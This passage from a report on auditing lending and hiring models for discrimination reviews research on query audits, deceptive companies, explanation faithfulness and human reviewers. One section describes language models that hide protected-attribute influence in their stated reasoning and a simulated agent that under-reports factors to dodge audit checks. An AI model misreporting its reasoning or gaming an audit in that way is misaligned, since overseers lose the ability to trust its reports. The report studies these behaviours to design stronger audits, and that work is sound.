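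Even the figure of 75 points assumes an ideal auditor who uses the whole budget on the 950 decisions that matter. That audit set would contain only refusals from group A and only approvals from group B, so it would be useless for estimating the gap. Verma and colleagues therefore also analyse an auditor who must check equal numbers from both groups and estimate the true gap to within a set tolerance. With 100 cases per group and a tolerance of 5 points, their formula allows an increase of 84 points. If the auditor draws 100 cases per group at random, about 95 of the 200 will be among the 950, which allows an increase of about 85 points.

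This is a worst case because it assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions and wants the largest possible gap. A lender that made the gap as large as possible would approve nearly all the future defaulters in group A and turn away most of the good payers in group B, and it would soon go bankrupt. Ordinary models also can't change their decisions for some people without changing them for similar people. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum model, on the COMPAS data about reoffending, very little room for change remained once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases.

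The entire increase comes from replacing the model. If the authority can establish that the model in use is the one it audited, the company can't reverse any decisions or widen the gap that way. Only the sampling margin remains, which is 14 points for 100 cases per group. One way to lock in the version is to have the company make a cryptographic commitment to it before the audit. A fixed model's gap can still change if different people start to apply, but the company can't secretly cause that.

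Repeated audits also help a good deal. A second random sample of 20 live decisions per group has a margin of error of at most 31 points, so it would expose a gap of 80 points. It would not expose an increase in the gap from 5 points to 10, so small changes are harder to detect this way.

### Choosing the queries

An auditor might hope to do better by choosing queries cleverly. Godinot and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. They measure how far apart the gaps of two models can be when both models agree with every answer the auditor has seen. If the gap can run from −100 points (the lender approves only group B) to +100 (it approves only group A), the result is

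range = 2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

For 100 cases out of 1,000 in each group, the range is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, or 180 points. The range depends on how many cases are checked in each group, not on which ones. If any pattern is possible, one applicant's result gives no information about the next applicant's, so no strategy for choosing cases can beat a random draw. The paper calls this theorem "No need to aim".

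This is consistent with the ideal auditor who limits the increase to 75 points when a random draw leaves 85. That auditor holds the upper limit to 80 points only by leaving the opposite direction completely open, so the lender could switch to refusing everybody in group A and approving everybody in group B. The range is still 180 points.

The same limit applies if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the company uses, because it has to allow for every pattern. Knowing the type is necessary for beating random sampling, though it isn't always enough. Technical documentation therefore gives an authority information that it could not get from queries alone. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can memorise any moderately sized set of answers and still predict well for everyone else, which is common among large modern models.

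Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of four common model types on data about students, defendants and incomes, with audit sets of 10% of each dataset. More flexible models left more room for change. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, and an honest company would choose those anyway. However, the configurations that were hardest to audit were usually within 1 percentage point of the best ones in accuracy, so an authority can't rely on commercial self-interest to keep models auditable. They conclude that regulators need either more than query access or certificates that the company has to produce and the regulator can check with little effort.

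None of this weakens ordinary random sampling of a fixed model. The theorem is about guarantees against later changes.

For simpler models, choosing queries can help. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor that picks each new case based on the earlier answers. It learns "bias probes", functions that compare how the model treats members of different groups, without trying to reconstruct the model. It then reports the largest gap between any two groups and the kinds of applicants for whom the disparity is largest. At the lender, it might find that most of the 5 points come from self-employed applicants. A random sample of 1,000 per group could easily miss this because it would contain few self-employed people.

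With random sampling, halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries. In favourable cases, each halving adds only a roughly constant number of queries to Ajarra and Basu's upper bound. This advantage depends on how complex the possible comparisons between groups are, and it shrinks for very flexible models, as one would expect from the theorem of Godinot and colleagues. A second version of the method tolerates some false answers, but only if the company falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half.

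The method may also reassure companies that worry about their trade secrets. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of such queries to identify the underlying model is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast way to do it in general.

### Checking answers against private data

The bounds on later changes assume that the company tells the auditor the truth during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that may give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its customers. The auditor has cases whose correct answers are known from an independent source. An auditor of the lender might, for example, get loan files from a credit register that records who repaid, submit them as applications, and count how often the lender's decisions conflict with the known outcomes. If they conflict more often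 than they would for an honest lender with a reasonably good model, the auditor has grounds for suspicion.

The auditor's data have to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor regards as plausible, because answers that look both fair and plausible always exist. A public benchmark dataset is therefore useless for this check, even if it is excellent for other tests.

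With private data, the chance of detection depends on the gap between the groups in the auditor's own data, the number of conflicts the auditor will tolerate, and the number of cases. If the data show no gap, the chance is zero under the paper's assumptions, because falsely even-handed answers then fit the data at least as well as honest ones. The lender's auditor has a better chance because its data do show a gap, since 60% of group A would repay, compared with 50% of group B.

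A gap of 5 points would still be hard to detect, because it corresponds to only 50 of the 2,000 decisions. Even if every false answer conflicted with a known outcome, the share of conflicts would rise by 2.5 percentage points. In the experiments, honest models conflicted with known outcomes in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task and the model. An auditor has to tolerate that many conflicts to avoid accusing honest companies, so an extra 2.5 points can go unnoticed.

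Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Depending on the task, a gap of 10 to 20 points could stay hidden. When they increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that could stay hidden fell to zero for only one task, an easy one: recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Good models all do well at that task, so the auditor can be strict. Predicting who will repay a loan is much less certain, and even excellent lenders make many mistakes. Private data can therefore expose gross manipulation of a lender's answers, but they are weak evidence that the answers are honest.

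### When explanations save queries

Explanations give the auditor information beyond the decision itself. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much this information helps an auditor determine whether a given feature, such as postcode, ever affects the decision, which is a narrower question than the demographic parity gap. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode until a pair gets different results. If 1% of all such pairs would get different results, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

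The saving depends on the type of explanation and the type of model. The most striking case is a counterfactual explanation of a linear model. Such a model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income − 4 × debt, in standardised units, and postcode has no weight. The counterfactual, which is the nearest application with the opposite decision, always differs from the original in the same proportions. For a refused applicant, it might have 0.3 more income, 0.4 less debt and the same postcode. If postcode had any weight, the counterfactual would have a different postcode value too, so a single truthful counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses postcode.

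The theorem assumes that the lender reports the nearest counterfactual across all features at once. A letter that mentions only debt does not show whether postcode also matters, so an authority that wants to rely on the theorem would have to specify the kind of counterfactual it requires.

An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "We approve nearly everyone with an income above €40,000 and no missed payments." Yadav and colleagues prove that in the worst case anchors do not reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because a true rule may cover only cases that the auditor could already have worked out. But in an experiment with a linear model of US incomes, typical anchors reduced the number of queries by more than half.

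A decision tree reaches its result through a series of questions about the applicant, and the explanation is the path of questions and answers. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but in experiments it needed far fewer queries on average. For a tree with 188 nodes, fitted to the income data, the auditor needed an average of 11 queries to establish that gender mattered, compared with 248 for random testing. For a larger tree for credit card defaults, the figures were 54 and 905. The saving was small in absolute terms on a dataset about forests, where random testing needed only 9 to 17 queries.

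All these figures depend on the explanations being truthful. If the company answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for decisions, the auditor cannot tell from the answers, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party should hold the model and respond to the auditor. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test the explanations. However, checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 1 percentage point by sampling may take about 18,400 queries under the bound they use, far more than the 300 random pairs require. When a company has a serious motive to lie, the auditor does better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

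A counterfactual is easier to check in part, because the auditor can submit the altered application and see whether the decision changes. But proving that no nearer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard for some kinds of model.

### One explanation from a distance

A person who is refused is in a weaker position than any auditor because they see only one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to being turned away from a nightclub by a bouncer who says that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. The guest can confirm that their shoes are white and that they were refused, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes. The real reason may be the colour of their skin.

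Le Merrer and Trédan prove that for any single decision, some rule that uses only permitted features fits the result. A person therefore can't tell from a single explanation whether a remote service is honest, however detailed or well worded the explanation is. This seriously limits individual rights to an explanation, including the one the EU's Court of Justice set out in 2025.

The traditional way to check a nightclub for discrimination is to send two guests who differ only in skin colour. Similarly, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the protected characteristics. If the decisions differ, those characteristics mattered, regardless of the explanations given. An auditor may need to submit many pairs to find a difference. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and swapped customers' attributes.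 Changing employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status together altered 4.25% of the decisions. Changing only sex and marital status, which the dataset records as one attribute, altered 0.27%.

They report that an auditor would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs, depending on the attribute, to be 99% confident of finding a difference if one exists at those rates. A simple calculation from the average rates gives somewhat lower figures, about 110 and 1,700. An authority with a direct connection to the model could test that many pairs, but an applicant with a web form realistically could not. A service that limits the number of queries could block the test, so an authority needs a legal right to run it.

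A pair test also can't detect proxies. If the lender has deleted the field for sex, every pair will receive the same decision. Passing the test shows at most that the model makes no direct use of the characteristic. Auditors still need to compare approval rates between groups.

Unlike applicants, authorities can also collect many explanations, compare them, and check whether they are consistent with the decisions. If the lender tells one person that it refuses anyone with debts above €20,000, but the files contain approved applicants with larger debts, the explanation is false as stated. Finding out whether widely used explanation tools correctly describe the model's calculation requires separate experiments.

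### Looking for a specific harm

An authority with limited time will often work from a summary of the model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that it is generally a mistake to ask for the most informative summary, such as a list of the features that contribute most to the score, though this is the usual approach. Their economic model has a regulator and a lender with partly conflicting aims. The regulator can't take in the whole scoring model, so it sees only how the score varies with a few chosen features. It sets limits on that relationship, and the lender is free to choose the rest of the model.

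The paper proves that the regulator should choose the features that best capture the conflict between its own aims and the lender's. If the concern is a disparity between groups, these are the features that best predict group membership, even if they contribute little to the score. In one of the paper's examples, an employer scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. The degree may account for more of the variation in scores, but if men and women differ mainly in their CV gaps, a summary that describes only the role of the degree will miss the disparity.

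Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. They fitted a complex model to predict credit card repayment and approved everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The regulator could see and constrain the role of only five variables. A general summary used the five that best predicted repayment, and a targeted summary used the five that best predicted whether the borrower belonged to an ethnic minority. For comparison, they fitted simple five-variable models that the regulator could read in full.

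| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | about 0 | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 3.5 points | 0.1142 |

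The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap in approvals, with only slightly more prediction error than the general one. It also had a smaller approval gap and better accuracy than both simple models. This is a good argument against requiring every lender to use an inherently interpretable model. But the approval gap was measured at a single threshold. In average scores, the targeted summary was only a little better than the general one, and the regulator's preferred simple model had the smallest gap of the five. A lender that uses a different threshold, or uses scores to set interest rates, might benefit less.

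The regulator in this study also has representative data on borrowers and knows which of them belong to a minority, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. The constraints apply to the lender's actual model, so the study does not have to deal with false answers. A real authority would first have to obtain this data and ensure that the constraints apply to the model the lender actually uses.

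Blattner and colleagues also show that a simple model is the better option when the conflict between regulator and lender is harder to summarise in a few features than the regulator's ideal scoring rule. For group disparities, this means that the regulator cares strongly about the disparity and no small set of features predicts group membership well. The disparity then arises through many weak proxies, and a short summary will miss most of them.

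## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Most of the theorems on explanations assume that the explanation is true. Real lenders produce theirs with off-the-shelf tools, and an honest lender with a poor tool can still give wrong reasons. Researchers test these tools for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the decision. They usually can't compare an explanation with a known correct one, because nobody knows in advance why a complicated model refused a particular person. They therefore rely on indirect checks, such as whether two tools agree or whether changing the inputs that a tool names changes the score.

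### Two methods, two reasons

Bordt, Finck and colleagues pointed out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that accepted methods such as SHAP and LIME can give different reasons for the same decision, and that there is no agreed way to tell which is right. A company whose interests conflict with the applicant's can then pick the explanation that suits it.

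*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) uses both SHAP and its own new method to explain a diabetes model's prediction for a 30-year-old patient. Under both methods, the patient's glucose level mattered most and lowered the predicted risk. But the patient's age raised the risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to the new method.

Both results can be correct, because the methods measure different things. SHAP estimates how the model's output changes when a feature moves from its average to this patient's value. The new method estimates how much knowing the value helps someone guess the output. A lender could likewise tell an applicant that their age counted for them or that it counted against them, and defend either statement. An authority that requires "the reasons" for a decision therefore has to specify what the explanation should measure.

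### Small edits, different reasons

Explanations can also change when the case has barely changed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured this for Workday, a company that sells personnel and finance software. They had six language models classify film reviews and news items, using 200 texts from each of three collections. To explain a classification, they removed one word at a time and ranked the words by how far the model's confidence fell. They then made small edits to the text, such as adding typos, deleting words or translating it into German and back, and ranked the words again. They used 18 kinds and strengths of edit, which gave 64,800 comparisons.

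The top-ranked word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller models. For four larger models that generate text, the average was 12.5%, and for the largest it was 8.3%. The classification had sometimes changed as well, but excluding those cases made little difference. For the older models, an explanation could therefore identify a different main reason nearly half the time, even when the text was almost the same and the decision had not changed.

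Synonyms and back-translation changed the top word in only 2% to 3% of cases for either group of models, but deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the newer ones. Some of these changes were unavoidable, since deleting 5%, 10% or 20% of the words at random removes the top word itself about 12% of the time on average.

These rates come from film reviews and may not carry over to loan applications. Stability is also a much weaker property than faithfulness, because a lender that blames debt for every refusal gives perfectly stable reasons even if other factors caused some of the refusals.

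### Lenders' tools on 3,000 refusals

US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and the rules discourage giving more than four. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, tested whether tools from seven companies and some open-source tools can find those reasons. The data were US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, and the models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Each tool had to name the features behind the refusals of 3,000 credit card applicants, all of whom had a predicted chance of default above 10%.

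The researchers checked the answers in two ways. They tested whether the model would also refuse other applicants who resembled the refused person on the named features. They also changed the named features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the named ones.

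Some tools did well on both tests for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than the random features. All the good tools used a version of SHAP and named the features that had pushed the predicted risk up the most. The weaker tools, which did poorly on complex models, used LIME or ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign. If debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.15 and income raised it by 0.20, a tool that ignores the sign would give income as the main reason for the refusal.

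The good tools also largely agreed, especially once the researchers grouped related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. This is more encouraging than the 2022 argument about disagreement. It suggests that a supervisor could rule out many bad explanations by requiring lenders to run these two tests on their own tools. But the tests only compare tools with each other and with the benchmarks, so they can't establish that the best tool finds the true reasons.

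After a tool names the features, the lender translates them into "reason codes", standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The study could not test this step because the data supplier had masked some feature names. A lender could therefore use an excellent tool and still send a misleading letter, particularly if it has to summarise hundreds of small influences in four phrases. Even an accurate letter may be poor advice, because for complex models, changing the named features often did not reverse a refusal unless the researchers changed many of them or made unrealistically large changes.

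The tools gave similarly mixed results when used to find the sources of a disparity between groups. Some identified features that accounted for a significant part of it, and others again did no better than chance. But when the researchers followed the companies' advice to drop the few worst features, fairness did not improve significantly and the predictions became significantly less accurate. Automated methods that took fairness into account while fitting the model found much better compromises between fairness and accuracy. These results would be expected if a disparity arises through many weak proxies. An authority should therefore see the new approval rates before accepting "we removed the problematic inputs" as a remedy.

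### Detecting a selective explanation

A company can also choose explanations that make its model look fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines one form of this, in which every explanation is true but the company chooses which one to give.

In the paper's example, a lender refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so by its own rule it should have given the second explanation, which changes only one. The paper defines cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one that the provider's real rule ranks first.

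The experiments used census data on incomes and a provider that avoided every explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the stated ranking rule and the random seeds (the numbers that make a randomised search repeatable), so it can rerun everything. When the provider claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, the auditor detected the selection by rerunning ten cases. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no problem, and only 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

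Rerunning the code shows that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations, but not what else the company tried and left out, or whether it chose its ranking rule after seeing the results.

An auditor with partial access, who may know the method but not the random seeds, cannot spot selection from the quality of the explanations. A provider that avoids some answers might have to settle for worse ones, but ordinary random variation hides the difference. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people, and in 25 of the pairs the selective run did better, changing fewer features than the unrestricted one.

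An auditor that has only the explanations can detect almost nothing unless the company claims to use a simple type of model. For example, in a model that adds up weighted features, extra income always moves the score in the same direction. If the company tells some applicants that a higher income would have helped and others that a lower one would have, its claim about the model is false.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should agree in advance on a specification for each sector, including the search method and the ranking rule. This would help and would take little effort. For a protected characteristic, though, an auditor with query access can run a pair test on Alice's application. If the lender answers honestly, the result does not depend on which explanation she received.

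### What past decisions reveal

Auditors often can't query the system and have only its past decisions. The Rule of Thumb method, whose explanation for the diabetes patient differed from SHAP's, was designed for this situation. It fits a simple sum to the past decisions, with one contribution for each feature of a case. While fitting, it repeatedly hides random features, so that each contribution has to be useful whichever other features are known. For the lender, it might show that learning of a missed payment should make an observer much less confident of approval, while learning the applicant's age should hardly change that confidence.

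Rawal and colleagues tested whether explanations match the model, using credit and reoffending models that decided by gender or race but led SHAP and LIME to name irrelevant inputs. In each of ten experiments, their own explanation method ranked the protected characteristic first in more than 89% of cases, and in six it did so in every case. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in more than 5% of cases only once.

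Rawal and colleagues also repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. Auditors without access to a system commonly train a stand-in model on its visible results and explain the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues trained several stand-ins with similar accuracy, between 69% and 72%, which gave different explanations. A company could easily dispute such an audit by pointing to another stand-in. Rule of Thumb needs no stand-in of this kind. In its results, as in those of The Markup's model, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand. Being sold by Amazon also mattered, which the earlier analysis had missed.

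The method detects which features predict the decisions, and these can differ from the features the model uses. An auditor could add a feature that the model never saw, such as each applicant's group, to the lender's records. If the lender refuses people by postcode and group B mostly lives in the affected areas, group membership may then look important even though the lender's model does not use it. That result would still be a useful warning that postcode is acting as a proxy for group membership.

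The opposite error is also possible. In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues altered the diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease. Rule of Thumb, their method, then gave age almost no weight, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. The paper treats this as a fault in SHAP and LIME, but for an auditor they may have been right. Age can affect a model's decisions in individual cases even if it doesn't help to predict them overall, and a person whose decision changed because of age would want to know. Rule of Thumb is therefore a good first screen for an authority that holds complete case records, but it can't replace tests on the live model.

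### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that screens applications can explain its decisions, but its explanations often leave out the influence of protected characteristics. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), found that models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a similar result in hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave models CVs with realistic details added, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Models could infer a candidate's background from something as slight as a college's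 name, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. An authority could have found the bias by comparing interview rates, but not by reading the models' reasons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The models answered each question and rated how much each part of it had influenced their answer. On a benchmark about social bias, the models often under-reported the influence of identity. One question describes an interview in which John does well at maths and Helen does badly, and asks who is good at maths. A model answered "John" and rated gender as having no influence, although changing the gender details changed the answer.

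This example is weaker evidence than it seems because the test swaps identity details between the two people. Helen may become the one who did well, and an unbiased model would then change its answer too. The evidence from hiring is more convincing because the auditor changes only the sex on a single CV, which avoids this problem.

### Checks that do not depend on the report

The more useful part of the paper concerns which of a model's claims an auditor should check. Each check takes several queries, so the auditor can't check everything. The procedure has four steps:

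1. The model decides a case and reports a number from 0 to 1 for each factor's influence.
2. The auditor chooses which factors to check.
3. For each of these, it replaces the factor with alternatives (three in the experiments), leaves the rest of the case alone, and counts how often the decision changes.
4. The model receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its report and the measured result.

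Concentrating an audit on the factors that a model's explanation rates as important rewards explanations that leave out influential factors. Suppose a CV-screening model considers five factors. Replacing the candidate's sex changes its decision 40% of the time, replacing the candidate's experience changes it 80% of the time, and the other three factors never matter. An auditor who tries three replacements for a factor can only measure 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even an accurate score of 40% never exactly matches the measurement and always incurs a penalty. If the explanation gives every factor a score of zero, the auditor has no reason to check any of them and the penalty is zero.

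The solution is to set aside some of the checks and spread them over all factors, regardless of what the model reports. With one check per case, the average penalties in this example are:

| Share of checks set aside | Honest report | Zero for everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 30% | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| All | 0.027 | 0.187 |

Honest reporting works out better for the model than complete silence once the auditor sets aside about 28% of its checks. With ten replacements per factor instead of three, the measurements are more precise and about 10% is enough. The formula behind these figures covers only those two options, so a model might still gain by slightly misreporting.

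Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chooses the report with the lowest expected penalty, using influences measured on the real models. When the checks depended on the report, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and reported zero influence for the other 36.9%. The 63.1% probably overstates its honesty. When the researchers added a bonus for reporting factors, the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1% of them, which suggests that these factors had no influence and that the agent had previously hidden all the others. When the checks were independent of the report, the agent was truthful about every factor, and when 10% of checks were set aside to be independent, it was truthful about 98%. A small reserve of independent checks is more effective when each factor either always or never changes the answer, because the measurements then contain no noise.

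The real models behaved this way mainly when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report. They then switched almost completely between staying silent and reporting honestly, depending on the rule. Without these figures they adapted much less, so current models probably leave out influences for reasons other than avoiding checks. The reserve is still worthwhile because it also catches honest mistakes.

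An authority that checks only the reasons given in a lender's letters, such as debt and income, will never test whether postcode affects decisions. It should always reserve some checks for protected characteristics and their likely proxies.

### Looking inside the model

With internal access, an auditor can examine how a language model represents sex or ethnic origin. The model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers. To correct the hiring bias they had found, Karvonen and Marks identified the patterns in these numbers that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models performed almost as well as before on other tasks. Instructing the models not to discriminate had not worked reliably in the realistic settings.

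The repair is impressive, but it helps much less with verification. The evidence that it worked came from comparing interview rates, which an auditor can do without seeing the model's internals. Neutralising one pattern also doesn't prove that the model has no other way to represent the same characteristic, for example through a combination of hobbies and schools. The authority would still need to know that the employer applied the edit to real candidates.

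*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) advocates research on model internals but accepts that it has had little practical effect so far. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, so their results may not transfer to real ones. Most methods need the model's parameters, which the companies behind the most capable models rarely release. Using them also takes specialist skills that few authorities have. In comparisons of ways to steer a model's behaviour, ordinary instructions and further training have often worked better than methods based on its internals. The hiring experiment is an exception, but nobody yet has a procedure that lets an inspector read a large model's internals and certify that it ignores ethnic origin.

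### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposed using interpretable models instead of black-box models whose explanations may not match them. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants misinforms the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. An inherently interpretable model doesn't have this weakness.

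Rudin argues that choosing a simple model over a complex one often makes a negligible difference to accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for defendants who are men aged 18 to 20, who are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or who have more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

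Credit may be harder for simple models, which predicted repayment noticeably worse than the complex one in the experiment on 300,000 US credit files. But they used only five of 518 variables, and a carefully built points score with 20 or 30 might have come closer. It seems reasonable to require a lender or benefit office that wants a complicated model to show first what it gains over the best readable one.

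Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods by their nature cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to every group. Certification, they argue, depends on what would happen if only a person's group changed, which observed data can't establish without assumptions about causes. This is a sound warning against certifying fairness with these methods, but an auditor can still use them to find faults. The lenders' tools that passed FinRegLab's tests would be useful for that.

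A readable model can also be unfair. Rudin's three rules clearly treat young men differently from young women, but it is much harder to see whether they disadvantage an ethnic group. The number of prior offences on record depends partly on where the police patrol, so it can act as a proxy for ethnic origin, and an auditor cannot tell how strongly from the wording of the rule. As with a complicated model, the auditor has to compare outcomes between groups to find out. Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications was interpretable, but it still treated groups unequally in a pilot.

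## Experiments with people who read explanations

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to an inspector who reads it and doesn't notice what is wrong. Experiments on this measure three outcomes that people often confuse: how fair participants say a system feels, whether they detect that it treats groups differently, and whether they correct its decisions, for instance by approving applicants it wrongly refused. A loan officer who feels that the hypothetical lender's model is unfair might distrust every score, including the right ones, and so fail to correct the wrong ones.

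The ability to detect unfairness is especially hard to measure. If participants see only unfair systems, someone who distrusts all software gets a perfect score. A proper test also includes fair systems and counts false alarms, but many experiments leave out the fair systems.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

Early results were discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, who all saw models that made the same predictions. The researchers varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see how the model worked. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently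 because they had too much to take in. These results don't undermine Rudin's case for readable models, since an auditor can test such a model by calculation, but they show that people won't necessarily spot the errors in a published points score.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws in models to see whether explanations would reveal them. Each flaw was a reliance on a spurious cue, a detail that happens to go with the right answer in the training data, such as a blurred background. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for. Explanations that assign a weight to each input also raised false alarms about models that had no such flaw. This is another reason for inspectors to test likely proxies directly.

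### Gender and a proxy for gender

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared bias based on a protected characteristic with bias based on a proxy for it. The researchers asked 350 paid online workers to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The workers saw ten applicants with an AI prediction for each, and later ten more. The researchers had biased the AI to predict repayment for three in five men and two in five women. Some workers saw each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university, and their model marked down applicants from women's colleges. Some workers in each group also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

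After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. Some workers in the university group also learned how strongly each college was associated with women or men.

| Comparison | Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Workers who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
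| Gender shown: chart or no chart | −0.89 | +33 points | −0.13 |
| University shown: chart or no chart | no clear change | no clear change | −0.10 |
| University and chart shown: after or before both disclosures | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |
| University shown: chart and both disclosures, or neither | −0.46 | +15 points | no clear change |

When the chart included gender, workers rated the AI as much less fair, yet they approved 13 percentage points fewer women than workers without a chart. When it included university, workers were no more suspicious of the AI and approved 7 points fewer women. Workers seem to have found reasons in the chart to agree with the model. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another, who knew about the bias, thought that an AI that discriminates "probably has a good reason to".

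The charts also made the workers 2 to 4 points more accurate, because the researchers had built the same bias into the outcomes that counted as correct. Judged by accuracy alone, the charts would have looked like a success. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the same doubt about research on explanations in general, since people may do better only because an explanation persuades them to trust the AI blindly.

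Among people who had the chart, learning about the bias alone raised women's relative approval rate by 0.10, and learning about the colleges as well raised it by 0.16. But these gains roughly cancelled the harm the chart had done. Workers with the chart and both disclosures recognised the unfairness better than workers with no chart or disclosures, but their decisions were no more even between women and men. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure. Because every model in the experiment was biased, the results can't show whether workers detected the bias or were suspicious of models in general.

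An authority could still use the idea. "Postcode lowered the score by 0.12" sounds harmless to an inspector who doesn't know that 80% of applicants from that postcode belong to group B. A lender could report each input's association with group membership next to its weight, if somebody holds the group labels. But like lenders' own reviews of single inputs, this could easily miss the combined effect of many weak proxies.

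### Reasons that look innocent

An explanation that lists only permitted inputs can make people less suspicious of a model that discriminates. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested this on 41 domain experts by asking whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender. Experts did not trust it when they saw its actual workings or an explanation that mentioned them. Explanations that left out race and gender misled experts into trusting the same model.

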